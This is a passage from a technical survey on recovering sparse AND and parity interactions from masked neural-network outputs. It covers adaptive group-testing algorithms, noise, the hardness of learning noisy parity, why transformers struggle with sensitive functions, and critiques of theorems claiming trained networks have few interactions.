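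Restricted isometry is a looser condition, but on their figures it still requires √p to be no more than about 0.4, so masks can keep only about 16% of the features. A mask can tell a set of four features from a five-feature set that contains it only if it keeps the four and removes the fifth. At that rate, only about one mask in 1,800 does. For nine features against ten, it is one in 17 million. If masks kept 80% of the features, about one in 12 would separate the four from the five, but the correlation would rise to 0.89.

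This argument rules out only the standard proof. Recovery with random masks may still be possible, because restricted isometry is sufficient but not necessary for recovery.

### Sorting interactions into bins

The method that works comes from group testing. In 1943 Robert Dorfman pointed out that an army could screen soldiers for syphilis with fewer tests by pooling their blood samples, since one negative result clears everyone in the pool. Masks can test features in pools in a similar way. A masked output is the sum of the effects of every interaction whose features all remain. Removing a pool of features therefore removes every interaction that includes any of them, and the output changes by the sum of those interactions' effects.

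The adaptive sparse Möbius transform, which Erginbas and colleagues published in February 2026, uses such tests to sort interactions into bins. Two tests give four bins. In the three-feature example −A − 2B + 2C + 4AB, one test removes B and the other removes C.

| Features kept | Output | Bins included in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | neither B nor C |
| A, B | 1 | neither; B but not C |
| A, C | 1 | neither; C but not B |
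| A, B, C | 3 | all four |

The first row gives −1 for the sets with neither B nor C. Subtracting that from the second row gives 2 for the sets with B but not C, and the third row likewise gives 2 for those with C but not B. The sets with both must sum to 3 + 1 − 2 − 2 = 0, so the search prunes that bin.

A third test, on A, completes the search. With all features removed the output is 0, so the −1 is the effect of A alone. The mask that keeps only B gives −2, which is B's own effect and leaves 4 for AB. The mask that keeps only C gives 2, which leaves 0 for AC. The search has found all four effects using seven of the eight masks.

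Pruning saves little with three features but a great deal with 100. Each non-zero effect sits in exactly one bin at a time, so at most s bins are live at once, however many sets are possible. The fully adaptive version of the algorithm chooses its pools using a splitting rule that Frank Hwang published in 1972. For interactions of up to five features among 100, the rule divides the features into five groups of 20. It tests each group, then halves any group that contains a member of the set until it finds that member, which takes about five halvings. The algorithm works through the bins in a fixed order and subtracts the effects it has already found, so it needs only one query to split a bin.

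There are at most s live bins at each level and on the order of d · log(n/d) levels. This gives the theorem that the algorithm recovers every effect exactly with on the order of s · d · log(n/d) queries. For s = 50, d = 5 and n = 100, that is about 1,100 queries, using base-2 logarithms and setting the unknown constant to 1. The computation is also light, at around 380,000 steps under the same assumptions.

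No method could use far fewer queries. Erginbas and colleagues count the functions with s effects of order at most d, where each effect is a whole number from 1 to s. Picking out one of these functions takes at least s · d · log(n/d) bits. A query returns a whole number between 0 and s², which supplies at most 2·log(s) + 1 bits. In the running case, any deterministic method therefore needs at least 88 queries for some functions. In general, the algorithm's query count exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order log s.

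The algorithm depends on each query returning a numerical value. If a query returned only whether any interaction had survived the mask, the number of queries would have to grow exponentially with the order of the interactions.

### When effects cancel

The search assumes that no group of non-zero effects sums to zero, but the effects of B and C in the example do. The search above still succeeded because its tests never left those two alone in a bin, but it fails if it starts with A.

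Removing A gives an output of 0, so the search prunes the bin that contains B and C. It then treats all remaining effects as involving A, with a total of 3. Removing B gives an output of 1, which the search attributes to sets that contain A but not B, although it is the sum of A's −1 and C's 2. The mask that keeps only A gives −1, so the search records −1 for A and assigns the remaining 2 to AC, an interaction that does not exist. The mask AB gives 1, so the search calculates AB's effect as 2 instead of 4.

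The final answer is −A + 2AB + 2AC, which has fewer terms than the true function and matches all five outputs that the search recorded. It is wrong only on the masks that keep B alone or C alone, where it predicts 0 but the true outputs are −2 and 2. A test on fresh random masks would reveal the mistake, since R² over all eight masks is only 0.56.

Erginbas and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough. It covers only groups of effects that some series of tests can isolate. B and C are such a group, so the example fails this condition too. It is an open question whether an efficient method could do without any such condition. The condition holds if all effects are positive, but effects in trained networks usually have both signs. In the BERT film-review classifier used in *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024), "never" and "fails" each have a strong negative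 effect and the pair has a strong positive one.

### Fewer rounds of queries

The fully adaptive search needs each result before it can choose the next mask, which is slow when the network could process hundreds of masks in one batch. A partly adaptive version fixes its pools in advance and uses earlier results only to decide which bins still need querying. It then runs each test on all of those bins together. The pools must form a d-disjunct design, meaning that for any d features and any other feature, some pool contains the other feature and none of the d. This ensures that no two sets of up to d features give the same pattern of test results, but the experimenter has to know d beforehand. A hybrid runs a shorter version of this design and then finishes each bin adaptively.

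The 2024 paper went furthest in this direction. Its algorithm, the Sparse Möbius Transform, fixes every mask before the first query. It chooses a few pools, queries every combination of them, and computes the bin sums. It then repeats the queries with extra features removed. If a bin holds one effect, its sum either stays the same or falls to zero each time, and the pattern identifies the effect's set of features. If a bin holds two effects, some removal takes out one and leaves the other, so the sum changes to another value, which reveals the collision. The algorithm does this for three different choices of pools. When it identifies an effect that is alone in its bin under one choice, it subtracts that effect from the bins under the other two, which may leave another effect alone there.

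| Method | Queries, for s = 50, d = 5, n = 100 | Rounds | Assumption beyond sparsity and low order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully adaptive (2026) | 1,100 | one per query | no cancellation |
| Hybrid (2026) | 1,700 | 280 | no cancellation |
| Partly adaptive (2026) | 8,300 | 170 | no cancellation |
| Sparse Möbius Transform (2024) | 1,700 | 1 | randomly placed interactions |

All these counts leave out constants, so they are only a guide to relative cost.

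The single round depends on a strong assumption. Subtraction can start only if the effects spread evenly over the bins, and Kang and colleagues prove that they do by assuming that the interacting sets are drawn uniformly at random from all sets of at most d features. With 100 features and d = 5, about 95% of those sets have exactly five members. The chance that 50 random sets include any single-feature effect is about 1 in 16,000, yet single words have strong effects in the review example above. The 2024 paper acknowledges the problem, noting that words with a strong pairwise interaction are likely to appear together in important three-way interactions too, and predicts that a more specialised algorithm could exploit such patterns.

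The 2024 guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning its chance of failure approaches zero as the numbers of features and interactions grow. In simulations of low-order interactions with up to 1,000 features, the algorithm did not consistently reach zero error, possibly because those sizes are too small for the theory to apply. The 2026 theorems hold for any number of features and whichever features interact.

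Unlike the 2026 paper, the 2024 paper tests its method on trained models: a tree-based classifier for breast cancer and two BERT models, one for sentiment and one for multiple-choice questions. On the breast cancer and sentiment tasks, its summaries had a much higher R² than Shapley values with the same number of terms. On the multiple-choice task, they performed about as well as the best first-order summary, probably because a single sentence usually contained the answer. But after the algorithm chose the sets, the researchers refitted the coefficients by regression on random masks. The results therefore show that the chosen sets were useful for prediction, but not that the algorithm recovered the AND effects correctly.

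### Noise grows with the order of the interaction

Noise here, as in the previous section, mostly means the many small effects that a short list leaves out.

An AND effect of order k is a signed sum of 2^k masked outputs. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) shows that if the errors in those outputs are independent, the variance of the effect is the sum of their variances. If the variances are equal, that sum is 2^k times the variance of one output. With a standard deviation of 0.01 in each output, the error is 0.014 for a single feature, 0.057 for order 5 and 0.32 for order 10. A parity coefficient is an average, so with 1,000 random masks the same noise adds an error of only 0.0003. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that small changes to the input can also lead to completely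 different high-order interactions.

Errors that are not independent can do far more damage. The AND effects follow from the parity coefficients by

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), summed over all sets T that contain S.

Suppose we add a parity term on ten features with a coefficient of 0.01. This changes each masked output by at most 0.01, but it changes the AND effect of those ten features by 1,024 × 0.01, or about 10. So a network can be very close to a sparse sum of ANDs on every mask and still have very large AND effects that the sum lacks.

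In the SPEX paper, Kang and colleagues report that the 2024 algorithm fails in practice for this reason. Several of them also wrote the 2024 paper, which includes a theorem about recovery under noise. The theorem is compatible with the failure because it adds noise to the bin sums, not to the network's outputs. It assumes that this noise is independent and equally large in every bin, and that all non-zero effects are the same size. But each bin sum is an alternating sum of outputs. With 64 bins, some sums combine 64 outputs while others use only one, so errors in the outputs would produce much larger errors in some bins than in others.

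The 2026 paper has no theorem about noise. Its algorithms require exact outputs and prune a bin only when its sum is exactly zero. In a trained network with thousands of tiny effects, almost no bin would meet that condition, so the query count would no longer hold. The obvious repair is to prune any bin whose sum is within some threshold of zero, but then the search would lose effects that nearly cancel as well as those that cancel exactly. If two effects are random numbers between −1 and 1, a threshold of 0.01 discards the pair about 1% of the time. Isolating 50 effects requires testing at least 49 bins that hold more than one effect, so the search could easily lose some. Erginbas and colleagues leave robustness to noise as an open problem and suggest that known results on noisy group testing might help, particularly for the partly adaptive version.

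Their experiments don't test these difficulties either. They reconstruct hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Each query returns the exact number or total weight of the links wholly inside a chosen set of points. The real data come from digital circuits, where a link is a wire joining up to 17 components, and from cell metabolism, where a link is a chemical reaction involving up to 331 compounds. These links aren't placed at random, so the experiments are a fair test of the claim that placement doesn't matter. But every link has a positive weight, so weights can't cancel, and there is no noise. The paper reports no experiments on a neural network.

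For trained networks, SPEX recommends recovering a parity surrogate and then computing AND effects from it with the formula above. The conversion only needs to consider the sets in the surrogate and their subsets. Butler and colleagues use it in ProxySPEX to find the mask that maximises the surrogate's output, because AND terms turn that search into an integer program that standard software can handle. The conversion is exact for the surrogate but not for the network. An error in the parity coefficient of a five-feature set changes the AND effect of that set by 32 times as much, so a surrogate with a high R² can still give badly wrong values for high-order AND effects.

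## Functions that have no sparse summary

The recovery methods are most useful when a network has few interactions of at least one kind. Some functions have too many of both kinds, and a short list can fail for them in three ways. The recorded outputs may be too few to determine the function. They may be enough, but recovering the function from them would take a computation that no computer could finish. Or the list may be right on almost every mask and wrong on a rare one that matters.

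### Too few outputs

A function on n features is a table of 2^n numbers, and in general each entry can take any value. Querying a mask reveals one entry. With 20 features, after 1,048,575 masks have been queried, the output for the last one could still be any number. Measuring weighted sums of outputs does not help, because fewer than 2^n linear equations in 2^n unknowns never have exactly one solution. This holds even with exact outputs and unlimited computing time, so it does not depend on a conjecture about computational hardness.

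A short list of parity terms would not even approximate a typical table. In the earlier example of random ±1 outputs for 20 features, the best 50 terms together explain only about 0.09% of the variance.

However, a trillion 16-bit parameters hold only 1.6 × 10^13 bits, and a table of yes-or-no outputs for 44 features already needs 1.8 × 10^13. With many more features, a network of that size can compute only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. The counting argument therefore shows that recovery needs some assumption, but not that networks violate the sparsity assumption. Non-sparse functions that a small network could compute are better evidence for that.

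### Few terms of one kind, many of the other

The parity of all n features, which is (−1)^|T| for a mask that keeps the set T, is a single parity term. In the formula for the AND effect of a set S with k features, each subset T contributes (−1)^(k−|T|) · (−1)^|T|, which equals (−1)^k whatever the size of T. All 2^k contributions have the same sign, so nothing cancels and

I(S) = (−2)^k.

With ten features, all 1,024 AND effects are non-zero and the largest has size 1,024, although the output is always ±1. Dropping only that largest effect makes the surrogate wrong by 1,024 on the unmasked input.

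An OR is 1 when the mask keeps at least one of m features. Ren and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises sky from any one of several blue patches. Writing each feature as a variable x that is 1 when kept and 0 when masked, the OR equals

1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x_m).

Multiplying this out gives one AND term for every non-empty set, or 2^m − 1 terms, each with an effect of +1 or −1, so none is small enough to ignore. For ten patches, a surrogate that keeps only the single patches and pairs predicts 10 − 45 = −35 for the full image, but the true output is 1. The expansion with both AND and OR terms avoids this problem because it represents the whole function as one OR term.

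Ren and colleagues also list periodic functions, such as the sine of a sum over the kept features. How hard these are to summarize depends on the period. If each kept feature adds an angle a, an AND effect of order k has size at most (2 sin(a/2))^k. When a is below 60 degrees, this limit shrinks as the order rises, and a low-order list can work if the total angle stays small. Above 60 degrees, the limit grows with the order. At 90 degrees, the output runs through 0, 1, 0, −1 and back to 0 as the mask keeps more features, and neither kind of list is short.

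| Function of ten features | Non-zero AND effects | Largest AND effect | Non-zero parity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of all ten | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Parity of all ten | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| OR of all ten | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Sine, 90 degrees per feature | 768 | 32 | 512 |
| Independent random values with standard deviation 1 | 1,024 | tens | 1,024 |

A function can be simple even when no short list of interactions captures it. The sine function is an example, since it depends only on how many features the mask keeps and can be described in one line.

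Random noise has no short description of any kind. Before counting a network's interactions, Ren and colleagues remove some noise, here meaning small variations that a short list leaves out. They allow each output to shift by up to 4% of the gap between the unmasked and fully masked outputs, and search for the shifts that make the effects sparsest. An AND effect of order ten combines 1,024 outputs, so in the worst case these shifts could change it by about 41 times the gap. The resulting list describes the adjusted outputs, so its fit to the original outputs would have to be tested separately.

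### A rare exception behind a good average

A summary can also fail when the function is perfectly sparse. Suppose a 100-word prompt contains 20 words that raise the score by 10, but only when all 20 are present, which makes them one AND interaction. A random mask that keeps each word with probability one half keeps all 20 about once in a million times (2^20 is 1,048,576). Suppose also that the rest of the score has a variance of 1 over such masks, and that the surrogate captures the rest exactly but omits the 20-word interaction.

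The surrogate's R² is then 0.9999, and a test on 10,000 fresh random masks has only a 1% chance of including a mask that would reveal the omission. But the original prompt contains all 20 words, so the surrogate is wrong by ten standard deviations on the input the experimenter wanted to explain.

This is consistent with the theorem on stable recovery, which bounds the root-mean-square error over all masks. That error is about 0.01 here. A search for large parity coefficients would also miss the interaction, because its effect is spread over about a million coefficients of roughly 0.00001 each.

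Masks close to the original prompt easily reveal the interaction among the 20 words. Deleting any one of them lowers the score by 10, and deleting two also lowers it by 10, rather than the 20 expected if their effects were separate. If masks keep each word with probability 95%, about 36% of them keep all 20. Whether the surrogate passes the test therefore depends on which masks the experimenter uses.

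### Enough outputs, too much computation

Identifying an unknown parity from random masks is believed to be hard when the outputs are noisy, but it is easy without noise. Each noiseless output gives one linear equation modulo 2, whose n unknown bits indicate which features the parity depends on. Slightly more than n masks are usually enough, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly.

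Many learning algorithms use only averages over examples, and they cannot feasibly solve the same problem. In Michael Kearns's statistical query model of such algorithms, the learner never sees an individual example. It specifies a property, such as "the mask keeps feature 3 and the output is +1", and receives the probability of that property to within a tolerance τ. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman give a lower bound for this model in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. If a class contains d functions that are uncorrelated with one another, doing even slightly better than guessing takes at least ½ · d^(1/3) queries, or a tolerance finer than one part in that number. The 2^n parities on n features are all uncorrelated, so for 100 features the learner needs 5.4 billion queries or a tolerance of one part in 5.4 billion. Estimating a probability that accurately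 takes about 3 × 10^19 random examples.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains this with Fourier coefficients. The hidden set affects a query's answer only through the query's Fourier coefficient for that set's parity. As in the bucket search described earlier, a bounded query has only about 1/τ² coefficients larger than τ, by Parseval's identity. So with a tolerance of τ = 0.01, each query can check about 10,000 of the 2^100 possible parities, and it gives the same answer for all the others.

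This lower bound is unconditional, but it applies only to algorithms that use averages. Gaussian elimination avoids it by combining individual examples, but fails when the outputs are noisy, because it adds many equations together and their errors accumulate. Blum and colleagues show that if each output is wrong with probability η, the sum of s outputs is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s. At 10% noise, a sum of 50 outputs is right 50.0007% of the time.

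Their own algorithm keeps the sums short. It divides the features into blocks and adds pairs of examples that agree on one block, which sets that block to zero. With a blocks, each final sum combines only 2^(a−1) examples, but finding enough matching pairs requires a very large number of examples. The running time and the number of examples are both 2^O(n/log n), only slightly better than exponential. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) describes whether a substantially faster algorithm exists as an unsolved problem. It also proves that estimating how many features the parity uses is as hard as finding them, so even the order of a single interaction can be infeasible to estimate.

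These statements describe how the difficulty grows with the number of features, and small cases can be manageable. With 100 features and 10% noise, about 1 in 38,000 random batches of 100 examples contains no errors, so a computer can run Gaussian elimination on many batches and check each answer on fresh examples. With 1,000 features and the same noise, only about 1 in 6 × 10^45 batches of 1,000 examples contains no errors.

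Proving the conjecture that noisy parity has no polynomial-time algorithm would also prove that P ≠ NP. The conjecture is separate from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had refuted that hypothesis, so hardness results that assumed it have lost their support, but none of the results here assumed it. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and earlier blog posts, puts the running time of the new 3-SAT algorithm at roughly exp(n/√log n). That is still far from polynomial and does not by itself make noisy parity easy. He also notes that OpenAI's large release of mathematical results that month included no cryptography, and that AI companies had only begun to test their models on it. Cryptographers rely on noisy parity and related problems, so the strongest attempts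 to refute the conjecture may be still to come.

Lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms are weak evidence that a problem is hard. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, studies the version in which each random mask keeps exactly k of n features. Two standard frameworks predict that no efficient algorithm can succeed with fewer than about n^(k/2) masks at any noise level. Algorithms built on Gaussian elimination disprove this prediction when noise is low. With 1,000 features, masks that keep six, and 0.4% noise, Bangachev's algorithm reduces the number of masks needed to detect a parity from about a million, with earlier algorithms, to about 250,000, ignoring constants. For much of the range between these cases and n^(k/2), nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm exists.

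*Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proves unconditionally that any algorithm with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many random examples to learn a parity over n features, even without noise. For 1,000 features, that threshold is only 5 kilobytes. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) raises the threshold to the order of n²/ε when each example's output is correct with probability ½ + ε.

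### Whether transformers learn such functions

Someone explaining a finished network can choose the masks, which makes even noisy parity easy, but a network in training has to use the examples it gets. Gradient descent averages over those examples much as a statistical query does. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem about using gradients to learn hidden parities that involve a fixed proportion of the features. If the gradients contain small, unfavourable errors, any method that uses a polynomial number of gradients does almost no better than guessing.

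Small networks can still fit small parities. Ren and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 1,000 random sequences of ten bits, and it classified all of them correctly. Only 1,024 such sequences exist, so the training set would have included about 62% of them, and the reported accuracy doesn't cover the rest. They regard parity as untypical of real classification tasks. But networks do learn it when a task requires it. For example, one block of the learned error-correcting code described earlier probably computes a parity.

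Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why transformers, the architecture behind current language models, struggle with long parities. Their measure is average sensitivity. For a function with outputs of ±1, this is the average number of input bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time. It is n for the parity of all n bits, about √n for a majority vote, and 1 for a function that copies the first bit. It also has a formula in terms of parity coefficients,

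average sensitivity = Σ |T| · F(T)², summed over all sets T,

so high-order terms make a function sensitive.

A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages. On a long input of n bits, changing one bit may move an average by only about 1/n. To change its output completely, the network has to magnify this difference, which it can do in layer normalisation, a step that divides activations by their spread. Small changes to the parameters then disrupt the magnification. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for a fixed transformer with ±1 outputs and very long inputs, a tiny random change to the parameters alters the output by a mean square of at least the average sensitivity divided by n, up to a correction that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. For parity this ratio is 1, the same error as replacing every output with 0. Parameter settings that compute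 parity exist, but they are therefore isolated points, and training is unlikely to find them.

Their experiments fit the theory. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small parameter changes affected the outputs. This fragility rose steadily with input length for parity, but for the majority vote, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. They also trained transformers on part of the table of a random ten-bit function, and the networks filled in the rest with a less sensitive function than the true one. The theorem has limits that matter for language models. It applies to very long inputs, does not directly describe the course of training, and covers encoders, which read the whole input at once, whereas most language models are decoders, which read from left to right.

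Low average sensitivity also doesn't guarantee sparsity. A majority vote over 101 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8, and transformers learn majority votes well. Yet its 101 single-bit coefficients are equal and together explain only 64% of the variance. The rest is spread over sets of three or more bits, including 166,650 triples with equal coefficients. A bias against sensitive functions also doesn't rule out rare exceptions such as the 20-word interaction, which has almost no average sensitivity because random masks so rarely come close to triggering it.

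Generating intermediate steps removes the difficulty with parity. If the model writes down the running parity after each bit, every step depends on only two values, the next bit and the previous result. Hahn and Rofin prove that sensitivity per step stays bounded for any process with a fixed, finite set of states. In their experiment, fragility stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits. But the final answer is still the parity of the whole input. If a masking experiment let the model rewrite its steps for each mask, describing the final answer would take 2^n AND effects, although each step takes only three. Evidence that single-step outputs are sparse may therefore not apply to answers a model reaches through written reasoning.

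In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) extend this account from the order of the terms to their number. They bound the error on new inputs, and the main term of the bound grows as the number of parity terms times the cube of their order. For the parity of all T bits, the bound grows linearly with T if the model writes intermediate steps and exponentially if it does not, though an exponential upper bound does not prove that learning fails. The theorem assumes that training finds a solution at least as small and as robust to parameter changes as one they built by hand. In their tests, the trained networks were better than the hand-built ones on both measures by a factor of about 100. The error gap also rose with order and number of terms as predicted, but they could not get training to converge above order five.

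Huang and colleagues train a transformer with every step of the parity calculation written out, then remove the steps in stages so that the network's layers compute them instead. They prove that a transformer with log₂ k layers learns a parity of k bits this way from a polynomial number of examples and then answers in a single pass. For 64 bits, this takes six layers and six stages. This is compatible with Hahn and Rofin's theorem, which holds depth fixed as inputs grow. The proof uses a simplified transformer whose attention is restricted to suit the parity calculation, and training still needs the correct intermediate answers. The result still shows that a network can compute a function with 2^k AND effects without writing out any reasoning.

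## Theorems that trained networks have few interactions

Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that ordinary trained networks rarely compute functions with very many interactions. The group says that a network's interactions must be sparse if its masked outputs meet a few simple conditions, and that most trained networks meet these conditions. It published a theorem making this argument in 2024 and a revised version in August 2026.

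The theorems respond to a doubt the group raised about its own earlier work. AND effects reproduce the masked outputs of any function, so Li and Zhang (2023) asked in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* whether interactions might be "just a mathematical transformation". They proposed four tests. A trained network should have few salient interactions on each input. The same interactions should recur on other inputs of the same class and in other networks trained for the same task, and each should consistently push the output towards one class. In small networks trained on tables, images and 3D shapes, they found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input, but they had no proof that such interactions had to emerge.

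### Three conditions on the average output

The 2024 theorem, by Ren and colleagues, concerns one network and one input with n features. Let u(S) be the amount by which keeping the features in S raises the output above its fully masked level, and let ū(m) be the average of u(S) over all sets of m features. The theorem has three conditions:

1. For some M smaller than n, no set of more than M features has an interaction effect.
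2. The average ū(m) never falls as m rises.
3. For some constant p, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m.

The third condition limits how fast the output can fall as the mask removes features. If p is 1, keeping half the features must preserve at least half of the full score on average. If p is 1.5, it must preserve at least 35%, and if p is 10, only 0.1%. Ren and colleagues defend the last two conditions by arguing that people use classifiers on partly hidden objects, so a good classifier should lose confidence gradually. Neither condition explicitly restricts the network's architecture.

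The proof connects these averages to the interactions. A random mask that keeps m of n features includes a given set of k features with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of sets of k features among n. For example, a mask that keeps five of ten features includes a given pair 22% of the time. Therefore

ū(m) = Σ [C(m,k)/C(n,k)] · A(k), summed over all orders k from 1 to M,

where A(k) is the sum of the effects of all sets of order k. The second and third conditions keep each average between 0 and m^p · ū(1), and Ren and colleagues deduce that A(k) is at most of the order of n^(p+δ) · ū(1). The δ is a correction that turns out to matter a great deal.

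A small sum could still hide many large effects of opposite sign. The theorem handles this with a cancellation factor, η(k), which is A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute effects of order k. It is 1 when all the effects are positive, −1 when all are negative, and near 0 when they almost cancel. If an effect counts as salient when its size is at least τ, the salient effects of order k contribute at least τ each to the sum of absolute effects, so

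number of salient effects of order k ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|).

With the estimate for A(k), the number of sets is on the order of n^(p+δ) · ū(1) / (τ · |η(k)|). If p + δ is between 1 and 2 and cancellation is mild, this is far fewer than the C(n,k) possible sets for most orders k.

### Tests on three language models

Ren and colleagues tested the conditions on 1,000 text openings of at least 30 words each from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The score was the log-odds of the next word. The features were ten meaningful words in each opening, which gives 1,024 possible masks. The team counted an effect as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest one.

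| Model | Openings that meet condition 2 | Salient interactions, average | Bound, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 184 |

The measured values of p were mostly between 0.9 and 1.5. For the ten-bit parity network from the previous section, p was between 9.9 and 19.7, so the measure separates that network from the language models.

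Sparsity does not require rising averages (condition 2). Openings that failed this condition had a mean of 43, 80 and 66 salient interactions in the three models. These counts are 1.5 to 2.2 times as high as in the openings that met it, but still under 8% of the possible number.

The choice of openings probably made the conditions easier to meet. Ren and colleagues discarded those where the model predicted a word such as "the", and those where the ten chosen words together raised the score by less than a threshold of 1 to 3 log-odds units. The second rule removes the cases where the score has least room to rise as words return. The test of condition 1 was also weak, because they set M to 9, which with ten features rules out only the interaction among all ten.

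### The bound depends on the effects it counts

By definition, |A(k)| divided by |η(k)| is the sum of the absolute effects of order k. The bound therefore amounts to a fact about any list of numbers: if their absolute values add up to T, at most T/τ of them can have an absolute value of τ or more. An average bound of 198 for OPT-1.3B, with τ at 5% of the largest effect, would mean that the absolute effects add up to about ten times the largest one. Calculating η(k) exactly requires all the effects of order k, and anyone who has those can count the salient ones directly.

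The estimate for A(k) is the part of the theorem that could have predicted sparsity in advance, and δ matters for that estimate. Ren and colleagues give an upper limit for δ, but it depends on coefficients of the order sums themselves and can be arbitrarily large when those coefficients nearly cancel. So the three conditions don't guarantee sparsity, even when effects of the same order don't cancel. The following ten-feature function shows this. Its score depends only on how many features the mask keeps, and is 0 when the mask keeps none.

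| Features kept, or order | Score | Number of sets | AND effect of each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 45 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 120 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 210 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 252 | −0.31 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 210 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 120 | −0.91 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 45 | 1.26 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10 | −1.26 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |

The ten-way effect is zero, the score always rises, and the third condition holds with p = 1.32, within the range measured on language models. All effects of the same order are equal, so |η(k)| is 1 wherever the effects are not zero. Yet 977 of the 1,023 effects exceed 5% of the largest. The order-six effects sum to 117.6, or 10^3.17 times ū(1), so p + δ is at least 3.17. The theorem's upper bound for that order is therefore about 1,870 salient effects, but only 210 sets of six exist, so the theorem holds without ruling anything out.

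The high-order effects come from small deviations of the scores from a straight line. That line, 0.098 times the number of features kept, matches every score to within 0.018 and needs only ten single-feature effects. In their experiments, Ren and colleagues removed variations of this size before counting interactions, as described in the previous section. Some of the sparsity in the first table may therefore come from that step, which isn't in the theorem.

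Ren and colleagues reply to one objection of this kind in their appendix. They have no upper limit for p, and they say they aimed to identify conditions that lead to sparsity, without guaranteeing it for every network. That describes their aim fairly, but the example shows that the conditions would have to be stronger.

### The 2026 version

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, summarise a network with an AND-OR model, which predicts the output for a mask by adding up AND and OR effects. To allow for small variations, their definition requires the model to stay within ε of the network's output on every mask. They choose the effects by l1 minimisation under this constraint and set ε to 2% of the average gap between the unmasked and fully masked outputs.

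The method comes from an earlier paper, *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023), which describes a trade-off between faithfulness and conciseness in which allowing a small error shortens the list of effects. In the ten-feature example above, the 2% tolerance is 0.0196. The ten single-feature effects alone reproduce the network's output to within this tolerance on all 1,024 masks, so the list can omit the other 967 salient effects.

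Two criteria replace the three conditions of 2024. The first is again that the average output rises with the number of features kept. The second is smoothness: the gain from one more feature can't change too abruptly. If v̄(k) is the average output with k features kept, then

|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

for some constant C. The ten-feature example meets this criterion for any C of 0.4 or more, so it is mainly the tolerance that removes its unwanted interactions.

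The new bound on the number of salient effects, which now means effects larger than ε, is U = M/(ηε). M has a new meaning here. It is the smallest total of absolute order sums, for AND and OR effects together, that matches the averages to within ε. The factor η is the corresponding total for the fitted effects, divided by the sum of their absolute values. The argument takes two lines:

ε × (number of salient effects) ≤ sum of absolute effects = (total of absolute order sums) / η

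and so, if that total equals M, number of salient effects ≤ M / (ηε).

The "if" in the second line needs a justification. The fitted effects also match the averages to within ε, so the total of their order sums is at least M, but it can be larger. Suppose each of five features has an effect of 0.3, one pair has an additional effect of 1, and the other three features together have an effect of −1. The average output rises with every feature kept. The order sums are 1.5, 1 and −1, so their absolute values total 3.5. A different set of AND and OR order sums, with a total of 2.7, gives exactly the same averages. Using 2.7 in the formula gives a smaller bound than the first line justifies. Using the larger total gives a valid bound, but that bound is again only the sum of absolute effects divided by ε.

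### Simulated averages and a measured η

Zhang and colleagues estimated how large M is likely to be by simulating sequences of averages rather than taking them from networks. For each choice of n, C and ε, they drew 10,000 sequences at random from those that meet both criteria, calculated M for each, and reported the 95th percentile, so one simulated sequence in 20 has an M larger than the reported value. The theory doesn't establish that averages from real networks follow the simulated distribution. For a particular network, it would be better to calculate M from the network's own averages, which can be estimated with a modest number of random masks of each size.

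No comparable shortcut exists for η. Zhang and colleagues say they measured its distribution rather than deriving it. On language models, η averaged 0.376 and exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs. On image networks, it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 for 86.9% of inputs. These values depend on the fitting as well as the network, because l1 minimisation makes the denominator of η as small as it can.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked interactions in language models during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers. Early on, the models lost many interactions whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled. Later, they gained new interactions of the same sort. A value of η from one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for another.

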